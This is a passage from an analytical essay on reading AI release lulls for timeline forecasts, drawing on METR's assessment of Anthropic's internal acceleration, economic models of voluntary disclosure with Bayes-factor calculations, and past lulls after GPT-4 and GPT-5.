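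These cases allow a rough estimate of v itself, rather than v relative to its usual level. Seven public models set ECI records in 2026, if both November flagships count. If Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra would each have set one too, v was 7/9, or 0.78. Adding the mathematics model and two of Anthropic's three unreleased models, on the guess that the third became Fable 5.2, lowers v to 7/12, or 0.58. The second figure is probably too low, since some of these models might not have beaten the public record and two of them might be versions of a released model. From either figure, v would have to fall by about half, to between 0.3 and 0.4, before a silence stopped favouring long timelines.

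The practice of withholding models also predates the current race. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR identified another unreleased Anthropic model, from 2022. The usual visibility share was therefore probably always below 1.

### METR's view from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives outsiders some idea of how far ahead the hidden models were. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff examined benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute, and historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to METR's summary, quoted by Zvi. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data.

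METR's overall judgement matched the near-doubling in the index scores, though it said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess, reported by Infobae, was that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it was very uncertain about this. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

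The investigation overlapped with the 67-day gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 on the public index, which was only a little longer than average. According to The Indian Express' dates, Anthropic finished training one of the unreleased models, Model 4, and perhaps Model 3 as well, during September and October. Progress had therefore continued during the gap, out of public view.

METR's chart of Anthropic's index scores suggests that laboratories are ahead of their products by less than the roughly six months people often guess. LessWrong commenter dprkay compared two internal models with public models of the same dates and found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). At the current trend of 29 points a year, this is about three weeks of progress. Six months would be more than 14 points.

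A second rough estimate comes from the change in the measured acceleration. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported progress at 1.7 times the old rate, and METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer unreleased models. If the trend of 29 points a year is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year. The extra 0.2 therefore adds about three points over a year, or between five and six weeks of progress at the new rate.

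Both estimates are uncertain. dprkay suspects that the internal models in the comparison are other versions of the public ones, in which case the gap reflects extra training rather than a new generation. The comparison also leaves out Model 4, which may have been further ahead. METR's confidence interval for the acceleration is much wider than the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. Still, a lead of three to six weeks at one company is too small to explain a four-month quiet period across the industry, unless the lead was growing during it.

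dprkay also disputes how to describe the acceleration. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the scores quite well, and so does a more recent doubling after a period at about 1.5. Each version has capability rising faster than before, so the choice matters for how fast the hidden frontier is moving but gives no support to a stall.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic's redactions removed most of the best evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

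The agreement let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. If METR had found a stall, it could probably have said so in general terms. Such redactions hide the size and causes of a change more than its direction. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

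### Traces of hidden progress

One objection to this explanation is that it can excuse a silence of any length. If hidden progress can explain four months without a release, it can also explain eight or twenty, and someone with short timelines never has to admit a mistake. Earl Warren's argument about sabotage had the same flaw, since in 1942 he took the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans as a sign that it was being planned.

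The objection succeeds against anyone who expects no difference between a stall and withholding other than the one they can't see. But research at this scale involves thousands of employees, outside testers and regulators, and the two explanations predict different things about them:

| Trace | In a stall | Under withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors with inside access | Internal models score about the same as public ones | Internal scores keep rising above the public best |
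| System cards and risk reports | No stronger models in internal use, and a falling estimate of the pace | Mentions of stronger internal models, and a steady or rising pace |
| Statutory reports on internal use | Assessments of models already on sale | Assessments of new models |
| Scientific results | Nothing beyond what public models can do | Results that outsiders can't reproduce with public models |
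| Staff statements | Disappointment with new training runs | Large gains from tools that customers don't have |

*Assessors.* A report like METR's is the best of these traces, because someone other than the developer interprets the scores. If it showed flat internal scores, that would be strong evidence of a stall. Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. But developers choose when to invite an assessor, and one with something to hide could choose not to, so the lack of a report would be weak evidence either way.

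Tests of public models can't show how capable unreleased models are. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, draws on evaluations of models that are already public. If companies stopped releasing strong models, the next such update would look much the same whether progress had stalled or they were withholding stronger models.

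System cards and risk reports for even minor releases can reveal something about the frontier. The card for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, included an estimate of the company's overall acceleration. The Opus 5.5 card, in September, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, so the public figures were already rising before METR published its own. A stall of several months should lower such estimates.

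Developers' own reports can also understate progress. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL). METR (2026) had already said that the February edition's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey used as evidence had too few respondents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the section relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published. A reassuring report during a lull is therefore weak evidence that work has slowed.

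California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They should be quite good evidence of whether a developer has stalled or is withholding a strong model, but the law exempts them from public records requests, so forecasters learn far less from them than the officials who receive them.

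The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is less useful for this purpose. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety report on a model before they put it on the market, so a model they do not release might not require one.

Among scientific results, mathematical proofs are unusually trustworthy evidence of what unreleased models can do, because other people can check them without access to the model that found them. If a company publishes a result that nobody can reproduce with public models, a stall probably doesn't explain its lack of product announcements. But a specialised system, or an old model running for much longer, could also produce new theorems without any advance in general capability. A lack of such results is also weak evidence of a stall, because laboratories don't have to publish what their models discover.

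*Staff statements.* Staff enthusiasm is weak evidence that an unreleased model is strong, especially at a company preparing to go public, as Anthropic was in November. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees using its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence.

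An earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim to mean that AI help is worth as much as having every employee do four hours of work each hour, and calls this very unlikely.

Records of work are somewhat better evidence of unreleased models than opinions are. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts code contributed per person and marks separately when staff gained access to Mythos Preview and when the company released it. Output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Repeated jumps in output without a product release would suggest new internal models, but a company would normally publish such a chart months later.

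A forecaster can treat the lack of traces as a second piece of evidence, alongside the lack of releases, with its own Bayes factor. Suppose that four months of withholding has a 70% chance of leaving at least one clear trace, and that a stall has a 20% chance of producing a misleading one. Finding no trace then favours a stall over withholding by a factor of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. A forecaster who began with equal probabilities for the two would now give the stall 73%. A clear trace would favour withholding by a factor of 3.5.

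The five kinds of trace should not count as five separate factors, because the developer controls most of them. A laboratory that decides on secrecy can stop inviting assessors, publishing theorems and letting staff talk, all in the same week. But outsiders would notice this change at a company that had done all of these things before. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would, within weeks, publish its own analysis of the speed of progress, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Silence from a company that drops such a commitment during a lull is more informative than silence from a company that never said anything.

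The last evidence of hidden progress comes from the first full release after the lull. If laboratories kept improving at 14 ECI points a year but released nothing for four months, that release should score nearly five points above the old record, whereas after a four-month stall it should barely beat the record. A developer could make the two cases harder to tell apart by releasing a weaker version first.

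## Why developers choose when to speak

AI developers decide when to reveal a strong unreleased model and whether to admit that they don't have one. Economists have studied such decisions since about 1980, mostly for firms that want investors to think well of them. Silence from those firms is a bad sign, and economists have modeled how bad. Their economic models fit AI developers less well, because a developer sometimes prefers to look weaker than it is.

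### When silence gives everything away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may be vague about the number, but can't lie. If the label promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Any seller with an apple to sell therefore does best by stating the true number. In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, buyers likewise assume that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

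Economists call this unravelling. Sellers of the best goods disclose their quality so that buyers don't assume it is average. This lowers the average quality among sellers who are still silent, so the next best disclose theirs too, and so on down to the worst.

Unravelling requires that buyers know the seller has the information, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers can check what the seller tells them. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. An executive's hint about an astonishing internal model is like the doctor's claim, while a model that customers can use or a mathematical proof that a computer can verify is more like the diamond's weight.

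### Why some silence survives

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. In his model, outsiders don't know whether a manager has news, and a manager without news can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea.

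Suppose a developer has finished a new model with probability p, and the model's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The developer can show the model or say nothing, and wants outsiders to think as highly of it as possible. Let x be the value that outsiders assign to a silent developer. A developer gains by showing a model worth more than x and by staying silent about one worth less.

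A silent developer therefore either has no finished model (probability 1 − p, average value 1/2) or has one worth less than x (probability px, average value x/2). For outsiders to be right on average, x must equal the average over both groups:

$$x = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + px\cdot\frac{x}{2}}{(1-p) + px}$$

Multiplying out gives $px^2 + 2(1-p)x - (1-p) = 0$, whose positive solution is

$$x = \frac{\sqrt{1-p} - (1-p)}{p}$$

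At p = 0.5 the developer shows any model worth more than 0.41, and at p = 0.9 any model worth more than 0.24.

To apply this to timelines, let a model's value be the probability of short timelines that a reader would hold after seeing it. A reader who starts at even odds expects 1/2 on average, as the rule about expected updates requires. If the developer stays silent, the reader's probability of short timelines falls from 1/2 to x. The Bayes factor is then (1 − x)/x, which simplifies to

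$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}$$

| Chance that a finished model exists (p) | Probability of short timelines after silence (x) | Chance of silence | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a model | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 95% | 5% | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 71% | 29% | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 24% | 32% | 68% | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 9% | 10% | 90% | 10 |

A developer's silence is worse news when outsiders are more confident that it has an unreleased model. A company that released its flagship last week has probably not finished a better one, so its silence this week means almost nothing. Six months later, p, the probability outsiders assign to such a model existing, is much higher, and the lack of a new model is a less plausible explanation for the silence. Leaks about training runs and signs of heavy spending also raise p. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly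 all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A company with that much computing on order can't plausibly claim for long that it has nothing in training.

### Waiting for a rival's news

In Dye's model, the firm decides only once whether to disclose. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, let the firm wait while other news arrives. In their model, bad market news can trigger immediate disclosure, while good market news slows it, so negative announcements cluster.

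With p at 0.5, outsiders value a silent developer at 0.41, so a developer with a model worth 0.35 keeps quiet. If bad news about the industry then lowers the value of silence to 0.30, the developer shows the model because it is now worth more than silence. If good news instead raises the value of silence to 0.50, a developer with a model worth 0.45 has a reason to stay quiet.

Waiting is attractive because a firm can't take back a disclosure. Acharya compares waiting to holding an option, since a firm that speaks early gives up the chance that outside news will raise its price further while it is silent. An "information blackout," in which no firm discloses anything, can occur just before expected public news.

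AI launches seem to cluster, but some would share a date by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, and four companies launched eight models within ten days that November. Segreto counts 23 flagships between January and mid-July 2026, which makes 253 possible pairs. Companies rarely launch at weekends (all 19 ECI record-holders from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra came out on weekdays), and the period had about 139 weekdays. If launches were spread randomly over those weekdays, nearly two pairs would share a date on average.

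Chance probably doesn't explain eight launches in ten days, when the usual rate was about one a week. Part of the cluster comes from companies launching several versions of a model together. Reactions to rivals may explain some of the rest, though the theory doesn't obviously predict them. A rival's strong launch is good news about what the technology can do but bad news about the silent developer's rank. The theory predicts a quick response only if the news about rank matters more to the people the developer wants to impress.

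Nobody can train a frontier model in the eight days between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a rival's launch can at most prompt a developer to release a nearly finished model early. Models released this way should also be middling, since developers would have released their best models anyway. November's launches fit this explanation, since at most two of the eight set a record, but an ordinary product cycle would produce the same result. Record-setting models have come at regular intervals, with no sign of clustering.

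The theory predicts that when investors are gloomy about AI, developers will release even a mediocre model, because it would impress investors more than silence. Several weeks of silence are therefore stronger evidence that developers have little to show when investors are gloomy than during a boom.

### Late scores and early previews

*Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a manager who may learn two pieces of news at different times. Suppose a developer may likewise have a coding score and a reliability score, and has published only the coding score by the end of two periods. Guttman and colleagues proved that, in their model, outsiders respond more favourably if the coding score came out in the second period than if it came out in the first.

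A developer that had a fairly good reliability score in the first period would have published it. If it published nothing then, outsiders can rule out some of the middling scores it might be hiding. Those scores are below the average that outsiders would otherwise assume, so ruling them out raises the average.

This effect is probably small for AI. The proof assumes that the time at which the manager learns the news is unrelated to the firm's value, but a benchmark score loses value as rivals improve. If the frontier advances 14 ECI points a year, a model released three months late has lost three and a half points relative to it, so the forecaster shouldn't give it extra credit for arriving late.

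Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2012), in a draft of the same paper, also predict that managers who care more about the short-term share price will disclose earlier, for instance before issuing shares. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, one day before it set the price range for its share offering and ten days before trading began. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before Anthropic fixed its final price. The dates fit the prediction, but neither is strong evidence that the timing was deliberate. Fable 5.2 ended a record gap of 67 days, so a launch around then would have been unremarkable even without an offering.

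Some companies announce models well before releasing them. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, about four months before releasing it on 16 April 2025. A preview lets a company claim the lead early and keep customers from leaving, but it also shows rivals what is possible.

The next model to set a record after o1 was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released 98 days later, on 25 March 2025. Because of that preview, however, the public knew for nearly all of that time that OpenAI had a stronger model than o1. A forecaster who counted only releases would have recorded a 98-day lull, even though OpenAI had announced an advance within days of releasing o1.

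Either count can work if the baseline uses it too, but dating each advance by its first checkable result is probably better, because it is too easy to announce an advance without one. If companies start to preview models earlier, some good news arrives earlier and release day brings fewer surprises. A preview also confirms that the model exists, so if the release then slips, outsiders can ask what went wrong.

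### Good news worth hiding

Under Dye's model, Anthropic's three unreleased models would count as disappointments, because METR confirmed that they existed and Anthropic still didn't sell them. But METR also found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, so the assumption that a developer always wants to look as capable as possible can be badly wrong.

Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 pioneered models in which disclosure is costly. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents Verrecchia's model alongside Dye's. Suppose everyone knows that the developer has a model, and showing it costs c, measured on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the model's worth. The developer then shows only models worth more than 2c. With a cost of 0.1, it hides the worst fifth, so silence still implies a weak model.

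Developers may hide their best models if disclosing a more capable model costs them more. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the firm's future cash flows. For an AI laboratory, that could include a training method or a score that shows rivals which approach works.

OpenAI published its internal trend in log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a base model predicts held-out text or code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", according to Hindustan Times, but he published them to argue for an industry-wide limit on development.

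If other laboratories could publish comparable figures, those that refused would start to look bad, as in Grossman's example. But laboratories train on different mixtures of data and split text into different units, so outsiders would struggle to compare the scores, and a laboratory can decline to publish without admitting weakness.

To see how much hiding the best models matters, take p = 0.9 again and suppose the developer also hides anything worth more than 0.8. Silence now includes some excellent models, and x becomes the solution of

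$$0.45x^2 + 0.28x - 0.212 = 0,$$

which is 0.44. The reader's probability of short timelines falls from 50% to 44%, instead of to 24%, and B drops from 3.2 to about 1.3.

Yet silence is still slightly bad news, wherever the upper limit is. This developer shows a model only if it is worth more than x. If showing a model always raises the reader's estimate above x, silence must leave that estimate lower than it started. Silence can be evidence of short timelines only if developers also release models that lower outsiders' opinion of them. They do, because a disappointing model can still make money. GPT-5 went on sale although many people saw it as a flop. A lack of product releases could therefore be evidence of short timelines, but this is less likely for a lack of previews, which companies make mainly to impress.

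In an early draft, Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) give a more general version of this point, which they trace to Acharya and colleagues. A developer that follows Dye's rule removes from the silent group every model that would have raised the group's average, so the group looks as bad as it can. If a developer stays silent for any other reason, some of those models remain in the group, and silence is a weaker sign of a poor model.

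A developer may stay silent because a dangerous new ability could please investors but alarm regulators. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) studies why silence can be the cautious choice for firms that don't know what their audience wants. It also cites a study in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones did, to stand out from those below them. Famous laboratories could likewise stay silent because customers already assume that their models are good.

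The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in Astra, the kind of news a company avoiding regulation would hide. Competition also discourages long concealment. A model that would hold the record for the average 51 days loses about a seventh of that time for each week its release is delayed, unless rivals are delayed too.

### Share offerings and listed companies

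Securities lawyers also use "quiet period" to mean the time around a share offering when a company limits what it tells the public. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company generally can't offer shares to the public before it files a registration statement. From then until the statement takes effect, it must make written offers mainly through a formal prospectus. Regulators can treat publicity that raises investors' interest as an offer, so lawyers tell executives to avoid forecasts and interviews.

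These rules hardly explain an absence of new models. Rule 169, a Securities and Exchange Commission safe harbour, lets a private company keep publishing the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers, including product announcements. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement on 2 November 2026 and released Fable 5.2 a week later. A forecaster should instead expect the rules to reduce predictions and hints from staff. Companies usually stay cautious for 25 days after listing, which for Anthropic means until mid-December.

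Going public changes a developer's incentives as well as what the law allows. *Voluntary Disclosure and Informed Trading* describes a trade-off for firms selling shares between disclosure, which helps sell the shares by protecting ordinary investors from better-informed ones, and strategic silence, which can raise the expected price.

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). As a listed company, it must file quarterly and annual reports and disclose certain events, such as a large acquisition, usually within four business days. Finishing an AI model is not one of those events, but if executives tell selected investors something important, the company must make it public.

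American law punishes misleading statements more readily than silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission doesn't break the main rule against misleading investors, but a half-truth can. Nasdaq's rules call for prompt disclosure of important information, but a company can wait if it can keep the information confidential and disclosure would harm its legitimate aims. A listed developer can therefore often keep a strong model secret.

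Insiders who know about a major unannounced model may have to stop trading, which puts some pressure on the developer to reveal it. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, and the company may prefer to announce any major advance before then. But according to The Tech Portal, its co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so they can ignore investors who want faster news.

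OpenAI is still private. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought it would be ready to go public in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company now seeks up to $20 billion from private investors, down from $30 billion, because interest fell short. Its plans to go public and raise money give OpenAI a strong reason to show good news, so a long silence in early 2027 would be harder to dismiss. But it can stay silent in public while showing an unreleased model to private investors in confidence.

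### What each motive does to the evidence

On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Some silences may therefore have nothing to do with weak models, though a developer with nothing to release could also use such a promise as an acceptable excuse.

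| Motive for silence | What stays hidden | How to read the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment | Weak models | Lengthen timelines, by more if a finished model probably exists |
| Waiting for a better moment | Middling models, for some weeks | Lengthen little at first, and more if the silence outlasts bad industry news |
| Protecting a lead or denying rivals information | The best models and the methods behind them | Lengthen much less; consider shortening if weaker products keep appearing |
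| Avoiding regulation | Models with alarming abilities | Lengthen much less, and look for reports to officials |
| Safety work | Any model that isn't yet safe to release | Treat the developer as if it had no news |
| Securities law | Mostly forecasts and interviews | Ignore the missing talk, but keep counting releases |

Dye's formula can include the safety motive. Let q be the chance that the developer would have stayed silent whatever model it had. An outsider can't tell such a developer from one with no finished model, so p in the formula becomes p(1 − q). If p is 0.9 and q is 0.4, p(1 − q) is 0.54, and B falls from 3.2 to about 1.5.

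A forecaster should estimate q from the developer's behavior before the lull. If the developer has previously named a specific safety problem and released the model after fixing it, its next safety explanation deserves some weight. If it cites safety only when rivals are ahead, q should be close to zero.

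## What earlier lulls turned out to mean

At least three times since 2023, commentators have mistaken a slow patch for the end of fast progress, and each time the frontier advanced quickly during the slow patch or soon after. According to figures OpenAI has since published, its base models had hardly improved for almost three years, so people who suspected a stall were partly right about OpenAI, though wrong about what would follow.

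### The year after GPT-4

GPT-4 held the ECI record for 352 days by the index's dates, before Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. In October 2023 Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that there were many reasons to think generative AI had reached a plateau, although people at OpenAI expected GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4.

GPT-4's large lead explains part of that gap. OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT set off the race to build such systems, and Anthropic did not publicly match it until March 2024. OpenAI was also not rushing to extend its lead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5.

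Progress then sped up. Epoch AI dates the break in the trend to April 2024, weeks after the lull ended, and by December o1 had raised the record to 142.7. A forecaster who extended the previous year's trend would have expected about 127.

Epoch AI attributes the faster growth to reasoning models. None were on sale in 2023, but GPT-4 was, and it already had the ability behind them. In the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that GPT-4 could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, and that this ability led OpenAI to train for reasoning directly. The next big gains thus came from getting more out of a kind of model that OpenAI already had, and a count of records did not show that.

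### Reports of a wall

In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many readers concluded that progress in AI as a whole had stalled.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which disappointed because its lower prediction error gave users so little for the price. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, says the model cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 10 times as much for output, and calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". Scaling laws describe how a base model's prediction error falls as developers add data and computing power. GPT-4.5's error did fall, and on OpenAI's own measure it is close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months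 later (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

The reports that AI progress had hit a wall seldom distinguished between a model whose error had stopped falling and one whose error was still falling but which cost too much to run. The two call for different forecasts, because more computing power doesn't help with the first problem, while cheaper chips will eventually help with the second.

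The evidence against a general wall was already two months old when the reports appeared. OpenAI had released o1-mini and a preview of o1 in September, and it announced o3 in December. *o3 is important, but not because of benchmarks* gives the models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be hard for language models. They rose from about 5% with GPT-4 to 29% with o1 and 87% with o3, or 76% when o3 used less computing power per puzzle. The ECI record rose by 12.7 points between 20 June and 17 December 2024, about eleven months of normal progress in six months.

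Sutskever was probably right about pretraining. The mistake was to treat a limit on one input as a limit on AI progress. By then, another input, the computing power used while the model answers, had begun to improve results.

### GPT-5 and the forecasts of 2025

The reasoning models raised expectations sharply. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected something comparable in two or three, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an earlier episode of Wiblin's podcast (Wiblin, 2026).

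OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". It beat the previous record-holder, o3-pro, released 58 days earlier, by 2.5 ECI points, which is a normal step. The name invited comparison with GPT-4, which scored 24 points lower, but the public had already seen nine-tenths of that gain in the models released in between. If OpenAI had released nothing for two years before launching the same model, many of the same people would probably have called it a breakthrough.

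Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, revised his forecast with more care than most and published the numbers in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He was forecasting when AI could fully automate AI research and development:

| Full automation by | Start of 2025 | After GPT-5 | Implied Bayes factor against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | about 15% | 1.9 |
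| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% | 1.2 |

He moved ten percentage points of probability out of the period before 2029, half to the next four years and half to later dates. About seven months without a large jump therefore nearly doubled his odds against the early date but barely changed his odds against the later one.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw good arguments for very fast progress that year. Developers were scaling up reinforcement learning and training much bigger models, and he thought the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by about August. Instead, it doubled about every 135 days. This was faster than the 185 days of 2024, but it didn't include the jump he had thought possible, so he lengthened his timelines. He expected doublings every 170 days over the next two years. For AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, the doubling time would have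 to average 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance.

One commenter objected that GPT-5 might not have been OpenAI's best effort, since the company may have wanted a small, cheap model that would match its competitors without alarming the public. This is a fair objection to anyone who updated their timelines based on GPT-5 alone, but Greenblatt relied mostly on the trend across all of that year's models.

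*METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that in METR's new estimates from January 2026, the time horizon of recent models doubled about every 106 days. That is much closer to the 96 days Greenblatt had thought unlikely than to the 170 he expected. The estimates covered models from 2024 and 2025, some of which were public when he wrote, so part of the slowness he saw may have come from METR's older and smaller set of tasks. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, well below what METR later found at Anthropic.

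This shows how quickly the evidence behind a reasonable revision can change. His revision could still be right, since the first of his dates is two years away.

### Forecasts that moved more than the frontier

Other forecasters lengthened their timelines too. During 2025, the forecast for strong AGI on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, moved 28 months later, from July 2031 to November 2033. Over almost the same period, from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, the ECI record rose by 12.4 points. The trend of 14 points a year would have given a rise of about 13.8, but o1 had started 1.6 points above the trend line, so the frontier finished the year close to it.

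Wiblin attributes the change more to arguments about the source of recent gains than to a shortage of new models. Training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, had not made models much better at messier tasks such as organising an event. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from longer thinking time, which developers could not keep multiplying without far more chips. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining. Wiblin found these arguments persuasive but was not very confident in them, because companies had repeatedly exhausted one method and found another to scale.

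The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of a rapid takeoff, lengthened its timelines by one to two years in late 2025. Its first model did not account for AI improvements becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The team would have had to correct this even in a year full of breakthroughs, so the revision shouldn't count as a response to a lull.

The mood then reversed. According to 80,000 Hours, the organisation behind Wiblin's podcast, many experts suddenly began predicting in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent. By November, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, recent updates from the leaders of the AI Futures Project again pointed to a singularity fairly soon, though Naam thinks those updates are mistaken. A forecaster who followed the mood would have lengthened their timelines by more than two years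 and then shortened them again, even though the index rose at an ordinary rate throughout 2025.

### The plateau inside OpenAI

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came i-th, then over N tokens

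$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{H}$$

H is the log-perplexity, also known as the loss. A model that narrows every choice to ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, as HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* explains. The quantity $e^{-H}$ is an average (the geometric mean) of the probabilities that the model gave to the right token, which makes the published values easier to picture:

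| Log-perplexity | Where it occurs | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| about 0.76 | A model that began solving long-standing mathematics problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | about 50% |

The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

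Pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from the large and expensive GPT-4.5, and began to fall with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Over the whole period before the break, the slower rate implies a drop of 0.07 to 0.09, about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. In the nine months after the break, the loss fell by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

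The difference between the two rates greatly affects forecasts. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate but nearly three years at the old one.

OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2. Cotra and Denain left it out of their fit and still found the acceleration. Their chart plots models by release date, so the improvement in training must have begun before February, probably in the second half of 2025, when public opinion about AI was at its gloomiest.

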